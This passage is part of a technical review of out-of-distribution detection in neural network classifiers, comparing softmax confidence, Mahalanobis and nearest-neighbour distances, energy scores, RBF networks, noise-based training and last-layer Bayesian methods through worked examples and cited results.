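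The paper's best-known result used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar data. The full method caught 90.9% of the scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN and 18.8% for softmax confidence. Lee and colleagues tuned that detector on examples from the same unfamiliar dataset. When they tuned it on perturbed familiar images instead, it caught 56.6%. The 2018 results are good evidence that features contain information that softmax confidence misses, but much of the margin came from the additions and the tuning. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) still uses the plain score, computed on normalised features.

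### Which inputs each score flags

A threshold on either score divides feature space into accepted and flagged regions. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* works out the shapes of these regions for thresholds that accept 95% of the training data. With two classes, softmax confidence flags a band between two parallel planes, one on each side of the decision boundary, so an unfamiliar input is flagged only if it lands closer to the boundary than 95% of the training data. With more classes, there is a band around each boundary, and the edges curve where bands meet. A density score instead flags everything outside the class clusters.

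In the example with two Gaussian classes, flagging points with softmax confidence below 0.62 covers only the strip where the two features differ by less than about 0.12. The Mahalanobis distance flags everything outside two circles of radius about 1.2 centered on the class means. The vectors (3, 0) and (13, 10) lie outside both the strip and the circles, so only the distance flags them.

The opposite happens at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the means. Confidence there is 0.5, so softmax flags the point, but its distance to each mean is only 2, well inside the circles. According to the paper, density usually also flags the inputs that softmax confidence flags. This point is an exception because the two clusters overlap there. Such an input is ambiguous between two known classes, and the training data may contain many like it.

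Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, build on this difference by using the entropy of the softmax probabilities to find ambiguous inputs and a Gaussian density of the features to find unfamiliar ones. They keep the trained softmax because the Gaussian mixture parameters that give the most accurate class probabilities generally differ from those that give the most accurate density.

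In one experiment, a network repeatedly chose which handwritten digits a person should label next, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by feature density raised accuracy to 70% after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never raised it above 50%, because high entropy mostly picks out ambiguous digits, from which the network learns little. The density version also used a network with extra constraints on its features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

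A true density score differs slightly from the distance to the nearest mean, because it adds up the contributions of all classes:

$$\log \sum_j e^{-d_j/2} .$$

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, call this the GEM score. They prove that under the Gaussian model with equal priors, it flags exactly the inputs of lowest density. They correctly criticize the Mahalanobis score for not being proportional to the density, but the practical difference is small. With $K$ classes, the GEM score exceeds $-\tfrac12 \min_c d_c$ by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. By comparison, with 500 Gaussian features, half the distance from a typical training example to its own mean is about 250. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the average FPR@95 was 57.03% for GEM and 57.01% for the Mahalanobis score.

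Softmax confidence follows the density much less closely. Morteza and Li plot two one-dimensional Gaussians with means −2 and 2, each with variance 1. At $x = 10$, the density is about $10^{-14}$ of its value at $x = 2$, but the softmax confidence is higher.

### Maximum logit and energy

Since softmax discards the overall level of the logits, one remedy is to compute a score before the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit as a score because they were concerned with classifiers that have hundreds of similar classes. If a classifier sees a photograph of a dog and gives two breeds a logit of 12 each and every other class a far lower one, the softmax confidence is only 0.5 even though the image is familiar, while the maximum logit is still 12. In their tests, the maximum logit beat softmax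 confidence by nearly ten points of AUROC with 365 classes of scenes, but by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, adopted the same score for recognising images from unseen classes.

The energy score uses all the logits. Its negative, the log-sum-exp $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, so the two scores usually behave alike. Detectors treat a high value of either as a sign of familiarity. Both are related to softmax confidence by an identity:

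$$\log\big(\text{softmax confidence}\big) = \max_k z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* uses this identity to explain why confidence performs worse. On familiar images, both terms on the right tend to be large, and the subtraction removes what they have in common. The paper also argues that training lowers the energy of the training examples and so aligns the energy with the density of the inputs.

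Morteza and Li show that this alignment can fail. The logits $-\tfrac12 d_c$ and the linear logits $w_c\cdot\varphi + b_c$ give the same class probabilities, so both fit the labels equally well, but only the first set gives an energy that matches the density. The last layer of a real network computes linear logits. Under the Gaussian model, its log-sum-exp is

$$\log\sum_j e^{z_j} = \log p(\varphi) + \tfrac12\,\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi + \text{constant}.$$

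The quadratic term that cancelled in the softmax appears here with a positive sign, so it increases the total for features far from the origin. In the example at $x = 3$, the quadratic term contributes 18, which more than offsets the −8 from the low density (leaving out its normalising constant). Adding the remaining constant, 2, gives 12.

As a result, the example network's log-sum-exp keeps rising along the ray, as the second column of the table shows, so using it as a familiarity score would rank the farthest input as the most familiar.

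| Input $x$ | Log-sum-exp, original logits | Log-sum-exp, after subtracting $6\lvert x\rvert$ from both logits | Softmax confidence in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.02 | −1.98 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 12.00 | −6.00 | 0.999994 |
| 10 | 40.00 | −20.00 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

More recent logit-based scores have the same problem on rays. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes one based on the observation that familiar photographs tend to have one dominant logit, while unfamiliar ones have flatter logits. Far along a ray, however, the unfamiliar input has the most dominant logit.

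The third column shows that the opposite can also happen. In the last linear region of a ray, each logit is a straight line in $\alpha$. If at least one slope is positive, the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp grow without limit. If every slope is negative, both fall without limit, and the energy score correctly flags the far input. Softmax confidence tends to one in both cases. Subtracting $6\lvert x\rvert$ from both logits changes the slopes for positive $x$ from 4 and 0 to −2 and −6. The last layer can do this with weight vectors (−2, −6) and (−6, −2).

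The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for both versions of the network. Training on that loss alone therefore does not favor the version in which energy works.

Weight decay favours the unhelpful direction. The cross-entropy gradients for the different classes add up to zero, so plain gradient descent on that loss never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero. Once the weight vectors sum to zero, the slopes of the logits along any ray do too, so they cannot all be negative. The maximum logit then rises along almost every ray.

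Measurements of trained networks fit this account. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* examined last layers from networks ranging from a small digit classifier to one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The weight vectors had similar lengths and were spread roughly evenly, with a cosine near $-1/(K-1)$ between most pairs. Vectors of equal length with exactly those angles sum to zero. The pattern is looser with many classes because related classes, such as dog breeds, have more similar weights. All-negative slopes therefore remain possible in practice, but they should be uncommon.

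### The feature norm as an inverse temperature

A logit combines two kinds of information about the features, their length and their direction. Leaving out the constant $b_k$, as Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do,

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert \,\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert\, \cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. The weight norms are fixed after training. The feature norm varies between inputs but is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class wins. It can only stretch or shrink the gaps between the logits, as a temperature $T$ does:

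$$p_k = \frac{e^{\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{\lVert w_j\rVert\cos\theta_j / T}}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert} .$$

The feature norm thus acts as an inverse temperature that varies with the input. For every positive input of the example network, the features point in the direction (1, 0) and the cosines are 1 and 0, so only the norm changes. It is equivalent to a temperature of 1 at $x = 1$, 1/3 at $x = 3$ and 1/10 at $x = 10$. This also explains why dividing all logits by 10 only moved the overconfidence ten times further out. A fixed temperature of 10 exactly offsets a feature norm of 10, but with a norm of 100 the effective temperature is still 1/10.

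Training tends to make the problem worse, because larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss on examples the network already classifies correctly. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that as a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of its logit vectors kept growing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

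It is doubtful that the feature norm helps a detector on real images. Zhang and Xiang split the maximum logit into the largest cosine and the feature norm for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The cosine alone reached an AUROC of 81.8%, slightly above the 81.0% of the full maximum logit, while the norm alone reached 56.9%. In two networks trained with other losses, the norm alone reached 43.9% and 64.9%, so whether a larger norm indicated a more familiar image varied between networks.

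*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) observes that unfamiliar inputs can have large feature norms, which raise their logits, so it scores an input using only the largest cosine between its features and a class mean. On the ray in the example, this stops distant inputs from looking more familiar than the training data but doesn't make them look less familiar, because the features (1, 0) and (10, 0) both have a cosine of exactly 1 with the mean of class A.

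## How feature distances behave on the same far inputs

Along the ray where the example network's confidence rises to one, its features move away from both class means. With the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a variance of 0.25 along each axis, the Mahalanobis distances are:

| Input $x$ | Softmax confidence | Distance to class A | Distance to class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0 | 8 |
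| 3 | 0.999994 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 324 | 404 |

For two Gaussian features, 95% of a class lies within a distance of $-2\ln 0.05 = 5.99$ from its mean. A detector with that threshold accepts the training example at $x = 1$ and flags the inputs at $x = 3$ and $x = 10$. It starts flagging at $x = 2.22$, where the confidence is already 0.9999. It also accepts $x = 0$, because features that small are not far from either mean.

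### Why rising confidence forces the distance up

In the last linear region of a ray, every hidden value is an affine function of $\alpha$, and so are the features:

$$\varphi(\alpha x) = \alpha u + s,$$

where the vectors $u$ and $s$ are fixed for that ray. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* gives the same relation in a looser form: magnifying the input of a ReLU network approximately magnifies its features. Substituting it into the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ gives

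$$d_c(\alpha x) = \alpha^2\, u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u + 2\alpha\, u^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu_c) + (s-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu_c).$$

If the covariance is invertible and $u$ is not zero, $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$ is positive, so the first term eventually dominates and the distance to every class mean grows as $\alpha^2$.

If $u$ is zero, the features stop changing, and so do the logits. The softmax of fixed, finite logits is a fixed number below one, so confidence cannot tend to one on such a ray. So if confidence tends to one along a ray, the distance tends to infinity, and any finite threshold eventually flags the input.

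The modified example network, whose only feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, illustrates the case where $u$ is zero. Its feature is 0 for all negative inputs, so the confidence stays at 0.881 and the distance also stays constant. The class B training examples have the feature 0 too, so the input −1,000 lies exactly on their class mean in feature space. Neither score indicates that this input is far from the training data.

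The converse does not hold, because the distance can grow while the confidence stays the same if $u$ points in a direction that the last layer ignores. *ViM* (2022) describes null space analysis, a score from other researchers that detects OOD inputs using the part of the features that lies in such directions. This part has no effect on classification but still carries information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

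Rays are not essential to the argument. Take any input and two classes $k$ and $l$, let $g(x) = z_k - z_l$ be the gap between their logits, and let $g_c$ be the same gap at the mean of class $c$. The gap is a linear function of the features plus a constant, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$d_c(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\big(g(x)-g_c\big)^2}{(w_k-w_l)^\top\Sigma\,(w_k-w_l)} .$$

The denominator is the variance of the gap within a class, so the distance is at least the square of the number of standard deviations between the input's gap and the class average. In the example, the gap is 40 at $x = 10$ and 4 at the mean of class A, and its variance is 8, so the distance must be at least $36^2/8 = 162$. The actual distance is 324.

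This inequality requires only a linear last layer and an invertible covariance, so it also holds for GELU and Swish networks and along paths that are not straight. It barely constrains the feature distances of most unfamiliar photographs, because their logit gaps are usually ordinary or small.

### A published relative of the result

The closest published theorem seems to concern a classifier that fits a probability density to its features. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) proves that for almost any input to a ReLU network, the fitted density of the input's features tends to zero as the input is scaled up. The proof also starts from the last linear region, where the feature norm tends to infinity. Any density that integrates to one and has bounded slopes must tend to zero at infinity. A mixture of Gaussians clearly does, since each of its components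 does. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting the responses of single cells, relies on the same theorem.

The theorem assumes that the matrix taking inputs to features has independent rows in every region. Charpentier and colleagues call this realistic, and it may be for their networks, which compress each input into a small feature vector. But the assumption fails for many ordinary classifiers, because a feature that a ReLU sets to zero gives the matrix a row of zeros. In the example, this happens to the second feature for every positive input. The assumption is stronger than necessary, though. The feature norm grows without limit whenever $u$ is not zero, which is true for almost every input unless the whole matrix is zero.

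### What a singular covariance can hide

The derivation requires $\Sigma^{-1}$ to exist, but often it doesn't. If some feature is zero on all the training data, or is an exact linear combination of others, the features have no variance in some direction, so the covariance is singular. It is also singular if there are fewer training examples than features.

One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance only in directions with some variance and ignores the rest. According to *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020), Lee and colleagues proposed this for the Mahalanobis score, and it amounts to using only as many coordinates as the rank of the matrix. Users can get a pseudo-inverse without choosing it. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the documentation for *sklearn.covariance.EmpiricalCovariance* says that the estimator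 stores one as its estimate of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Ignoring a direction can make the distance miss a feature's growth far from the training data. In the example, suppose every training point of class A lies exactly at $x = 1$, while those of class B vary. The first feature is then 1 throughout class A and 0 throughout class B, so it has no variance within either class and the pseudo-inverse drops it. At $x = 10$, the only remaining feature is 0, the same as at the mean of class A, so the distance is 0, and the confidence is within 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of one.

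Another remedy is to add a small number to the diagonal of the covariance before inverting it. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studies classifiers of electrical brain recordings, adds 10⁻⁵. In the case above, this changes the distance at $x = 10$ from 0 to 8.1 million. This restores the guarantee, but a harmless new example of class A at $x = 1.1$ gets a distance of 1,000, which a threshold of 5.99 would reject. The operator would have to set a new threshold using held-out examples. scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* guide describes a related remedy, shrinkage, for covariances that cannot be inverted for numerical reasons.

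*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the trade-off exists even when the covariance is invertible, because the distance still gives the most weight to movement along directions with little variance.

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) treat much of that sensitivity as noise. They work with large pretrained image models applied to new classes, where many of the model's features may go unused. They keep only the highest-variance directions, enough to account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variances fall off slowly. Averaged over groups of similar or dissimilar unfamiliar datasets, their score beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is fair evidence that the dropped directions hurt performance on ordinary pictures. However, the comparisons don't test far inputs, and the score doesn't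 measure growth along the dropped directions.

The distance misses the growth completely only if $u$ lies entirely within the dropped directions. With hundreds of features that would be unlikely, unless the far input activates features that were inactive throughout training, which a pseudo-inverse ignores.

### The nearest-neighbour method

A detector can avoid the covariance altogether by comparing an input with individual training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed the standard version, which works on a trained network as follows:

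1. Pass every training image through the network, divide its feature vector by its norm, and store the result.
2. Do the same with the new image.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new vector to each stored one, and sort the distances.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest as the score.
5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, typically set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass.

The method sets its threshold without unfamiliar images. The number $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, chosen by validation from ten values between 1 and 5,000. A random 1% of the ImageNet training set, with $k$ cut to 10, worked about as well as the full set, so the method doesn't need to store a million vectors.

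The score is a rough density estimate. The larger a ball around the new vector must be to contain $k$ training vectors, the lower the density there. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the score is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability of being in-distribution if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training examples are rare. Nobody knows how real unfamiliar inputs are spread, so the theorem justifies the score's form more than it predicts the score's accuracy.

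The nearest-neighbour method does not require a Gaussian model. This is an advantage because a statistical test rejected normality for the features of every class that Sun and colleagues examined. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR@95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. On house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 9.2% against 28.0%.

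Without the division by the norm, the guarantee for far inputs would hold here too. If $R$ is the largest feature norm in the training set, the distance from $\alpha u + s$ to any training vector is at least $\lVert \alpha u + s\rVert - R$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases whenever $u$ is not zero. Computing this distance requires no matrix inversion and takes every direction into account.

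Suppose the training features in the example are (0.9, 0), (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) for class A and their mirror images for class B, and $k$ is 2. The second-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away from the input 1 and 9 away from the input 10.

### How normalisation removes the guarantee

After the division, all three stored vectors of class A become (1, 0), as do the feature vectors of the inputs 1 and 10. Both inputs now have a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, so this distance can't distinguish the far input from a normal member of its class. The far input's softmax confidence, which the network still computes from the original features, is practically one, so the input looks familiar by both measures.

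In general, the normalised features converge to a fixed direction:

$$\frac{\alpha u + s}{\lVert \alpha u + s\rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} .$$

Any distance computed from the normalized features therefore also converges. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, or at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if the features come out of a ReLU and are never negative. Whether a far input is flagged depends on whether $u$ points in a direction that is common in the training data, which the theorem about confidence does not determine. A network with 500 features has plenty of unusual directions, and a far input whose features end up pointing in one of them is still flagged, however large $\alpha$ becomes.

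An experiment with radar images suggests that the normalised nearest-neighbour method can work in practice even without the guarantee. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in radar images and applied the method with a threshold meant to accept 99% of the training distribution. In all four networks they examined closely, and for $k$ of 1, 10 and 100, the method flagged all 7,200 noise images and all 7,200 photographs of small objects as out-of-distribution. These images had not been scaled up along a ray, so the experiment tested the method on unfamiliar inputs but not in the limit.

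The same detector also flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated radar images at $k = 1$. The networks had trained on copies with heavy added noise, but they still classified most of the clean images correctly. A large feature distance indicates an unusual input, but not necessarily a wrong prediction.

Practitioners normalise features, even though this gives up a guarantee, because it helps a great deal on real photographs. In an ImageNet network trained to pull images of the same class together, Sun and colleagues found that normalising lowered the FPR@95 of the nearest-neighbour score by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without normalisation, the detector accepted nearly all of the unfamiliar images. The familiar images had larger feature norms than the unfamiliar ones, which also put the familiar images farther from each other.

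*Mahalanobis++* reports a similar benefit for the Mahalanobis distance in 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. One of its experiments is close to the derivation above. Artificially lengthening the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made the ordinary Mahalanobis distance better at detecting those images, and shortening the vectors made it worse. Feature vectors lengthen as an input moves out along a ray, but many unfamiliar photographs have short ones.

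Normalised features remain the default for nearest-neighbour scores, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still uses them in its nearest-neighbour baseline. A detector could combine distances between normalised features with a separate check that flags any input whose original feature norm is far above the training range. This check eventually flags inputs along every ray where confidence tends to one. It would add few false alarms if the cutoff were high enough, but it would not catch unfamiliar inputs with ordinary norms.

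### A classifier with distance built in

So far the distance has been a separate alarm, and the classifier itself remains certain about far inputs. A radial basis function (RBF) network avoids this by computing its logits from the distances to the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \beta_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x-x_l\rVert^2} .$$

Each training input contributes a bump that is highest at the input and fades with distance. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the bump fades, and the learned weights $\beta_{kl}$ set how much it adds to each class.

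Hein and colleagues, who proved that such a network becomes unsure far from its training data, also calculated how far is enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $M$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |\beta_{jl} - \beta_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. If

$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\!\left(\frac{M}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right),$$

then each of the $K$ class probabilities is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$.

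The proof bounds the gaps between logits. Each bump's height at $x$ is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits differ by more than $M e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition on $r$ makes this at most $\log(1+K\varepsilon)$. The probability of class $k$ is $1/\sum_j e^{z_j - z_k}$, and each of the $K$ terms in that sum lies between $1/(1+K\varepsilon)$ and $1+K\varepsilon$. The probability is therefore at most $(1+K\varepsilon)/K = 1/K + \varepsilon$, and a similar step gives the lower bound.

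For $\gamma = 1$, $M = 10$, ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the required distance is $\sqrt{\ln(10/\ln 1.1)} \approx 2.2$. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Larger weights increase the distance only slightly, to 3.4 when $M = 10{,}000$. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more, since reducing it to 0.01 makes each of these distances ten times as long.

An RBF version of the example needs two bumps, with $z_A = 4e^{-(x-1)^2}$ and $z_B = 4e^{-(x+1)^2}$.

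| Input $x$ | Confidence of the ReLU network | Confidence of the RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.999994 | 0.518 |
| 10 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.5 |

The two networks are about equally confident at the training example and disagree completely at 3.

This result depends on the evidence for every class fading to the same value far from the data, so that being slightly closer to one class makes practically no difference. Computing the logits from distances is not enough. The Gaussian model's logits $-\tfrac12 d_c$ are also computed from distances, yet they give the same confidences as the ReLU network. At $x = 10$ they are −162 and −202, and softmax turns the gap of 40 into near-certainty. The RBF network applies the exponential to each distance before comparing the classes, so both bumps, and the gap between them, are practically zero.

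The classifier of Charpentier and colleagues gets the same effect from its fitted density. It treats the density at an input's features as a number of imaginary observations $n$, and mixes the network's own class probabilities $\chi$ with a cautious default $\chi_0$, which carries a fixed weight $n_0$:

$$\frac{n_0\,\chi_0 + n\,\chi}{n_0 + n} .$$

Along a ray, $\chi$ may approach probability 1 for one class, but $n$ tends to zero, so the prediction returns to the default probabilities. If these are equal for all classes, the prediction far from the data approaches equal probability for every class.

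The RBF theorem uses distances between raw inputs, which are a poor guide to how similar images are. Placing the bumps in feature space would make the distances more meaningful, and with unnormalised features, confidence would still fall to $1/K$ on every ray where $u$ is not zero. However, an unfamiliar input could then get high confidence if the network mapped it to familiar features. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a guarantee like the RBF network's.

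## Changing the network so that confidence stays bounded

Hein and colleagues saw two ways to make a ReLU network's confidence on distant inputs as low as an RBF network's. They could add a separate generative model of which inputs are familiar, or train the network to give low confidence on inputs that plainly belong to no class. They chose training because generative models had recently been found to assign high density to unfamiliar images. Later methods added a separate model of familiar inputs or changed the last layer.

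### Training on noise

The simpler of their two methods, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images. For each noise image $z$ it adds the loss

$$\log \max_k p_k(z),$$

which is smallest when all classes have the same probability. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half are uniform noise. All are then blurred and stretched back to the full range of pixel values.

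Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident. The search takes 40 gradient steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then trains on the resulting image, which still looks like noise. The table gives the mean softmax confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. For the "adversarial noise" row, Hein and colleagues ran the same search with 200 steps.

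| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise images, but a short search around those images still found inputs that the network classified with near-certainty. ACET largely fixed this without reducing accuracy. Both methods also lowered confidence on house numbers, which were not in the training data, but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10.

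ACET delays high confidence along rays but does not prevent it. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier that brings a noise image to 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For SVHN it rose from 28.1 to 49.8, for MNIST from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, and for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. The theorem still applies because training does not change the architecture. The noise images used in training all have pixels between 0 and 1, so training does not directly constrain the network in the outer linear regions.

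This may be good enough for images, since real pixels cannot leave that range, but blood measurements and dates have no such limit. ACET cut the share of clipped noise images that received over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, though only to 50.2% for SVHN.

### A Gaussian over the last layer's weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* leaves the trained features alone and treats the last layer's weights as uncertain. With two classes only the gap between the logits matters, so one weight vector $w = w_A - w_B$ is enough. The method replaces $w$ with a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ is the trained weight vector and whose covariance is $S$. Leaving out the constant, the gap then has mean $\mu\cdot\varphi$ and variance $\varphi^\top S\,\varphi$. Averaging the class probability over this Gaussian gives, to a good approximation,

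$$\text{confidence} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu\cdot\varphi|}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\varphi^\top S\,\varphi}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

On the last stretch of a ray the features are $\alpha u + s$. The numerator grows like $\alpha\,|\mu\cdot u|$ and the square root like $\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}u^\top S u}$. The factor $\alpha$ cancels, and if $u$ is not zero the confidence levels off at

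$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu\cdot u|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,u^\top S\,u}}\right) < 1 .$$

Each weight vector drawn from the Gaussian acts like a member of an ensemble. Far from the training data, nearly every one assigns class A a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average probability of A is roughly the fraction of weight vectors that favor A over B. Moving further out does not change this fraction.

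In the example network $\mu$ is (4, −4). The table assumes that the two weights are independent and have equal variance.

| Input $x$ | Trained weights only | Weight variance 4 | Weight variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.999994 | 0.956 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.960 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.831 |

These values come from the approximate formula. The exact limits, which are the shares of votes, are 0.977 and 0.841.

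Confidence no longer tends to one, but it still rises with distance, so a threshold fails here for the same reason as after temperature scaling. Raising the weight variance lowers confidence on training examples as well as on far inputs. The paper proves this for its method of choosing $S$, where a wider prior on the weights reduces confidence everywhere.

Where the repair does better than this, the reason lies in the variance term. $\varphi^\top S\,\varphi$ is a squared length of the feature vector, measured with the matrix $S$, so it brings back a quantity much like the $\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi$ that cancelled out of the softmax. The paper computes $S$ with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. For two classes this gives

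$$S^{-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,I ,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class A for training example $i$ and $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight. Directions that the training features rarely use have a large variance in $S$. A far input whose features grow in such a direction gets a low confidence, while one whose features grow along a familiar direction, as in the example, does not.

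The method needs no retraining, and under the approximate formula it never changes the predicted class, because the fraction inside $\sigma$ has the same sign as $\mu\cdot\varphi$. It does need a value for $\sigma_0^2$, and the paper chooses one that keeps confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on uniform noise, so this method also uses noise.

Its tests on pairs of easily confused classes agree with the theory. For two CIFAR-10 classes and noise images multiplied by 100, mean confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, and the AUROC was 99.5%. However, mean confidence on real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

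The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with ten classes are mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, which separated the noise perfectly from real images. The MNIST network's confidence stayed at 99.9%, with an AUROC of 9.6%, far worse than guessing. The MNIST result contradicts the paper's conclusion that all its Bayesian methods perform well on far inputs. Putting a Gaussian over the weights of every layer lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6% and raised its AUROC to 97.3%. But with that version, predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set took 151 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the last-layer version and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

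### When familiar data accumulate

Every training example adds a term to $S^{-1}$, so the weight variance shrinks as the training set grows. In the example network, a class A example at $x=1$ adds 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, to the inverse variance of the first weight. If the prior is wide enough to ignore and the trained weights stay the same, 14 such examples give a variance of 4, and 1,400 give 0.04. With 1,400 examples, the limit of the confidence is within $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$ of one. This is still below one, as the theorem requires, but the difference is too small to be useful in practice.

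*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses this to object to the whole approach. With unlimited familiar data, the weights would be known exactly, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so weight uncertainty cannot be what OOD detection needs to measure. To test this, the researchers took the features of a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They put a Gaussian over its weights with the same Laplace approximation and increased the amount of training data. As the Gaussian narrowed, OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with fixed weights.

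The objection is right for directions that the training features cover. In a direction they never use, the sum adds nothing and the variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$, however many examples there are. The prediction therefore remains uncertain for a far input that activates features that were inactive throughout training. A Mahalanobis distance with a pseudo-inverse misses growth in these directions. But an unfamiliar input need not activate such features, and the three-class experiment suggests that many do not.

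The objection is also much weaker when there is little relevant data. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan, the date and the patient's earlier records. One network takes the earlier records and outputs last-layer weights for that patient. They fit the Gaussian over those weights to that patient's records alone, so adding more patients does not shrink the uncertainty about any one of them. The training set has 942 observations of 242 people, or about four per person.

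Distance from the training data is measured in years here. The training scans date from 2005 to 2008 and the late test scans from 2016 to 2025. Hoffmann and Klein extend the original theorem to the case where only some of the inputs grow. Their extension requires the logits to have different slopes with respect to the date. They do not state this condition, which is similar to the one Ulmer and Cinà imposed for a single variable.

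They report that the Bayesian version predicts long-term progression substantially better than the same model with fixed weights. However, they had only 103 late observations, and they set the prior variance using a small fraction of data that included the late period. The two-class theorem does not cover their three disease stages, so the evidence for the repair comes from these data and a simulation.

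### Uncertainty that outgrows the logits

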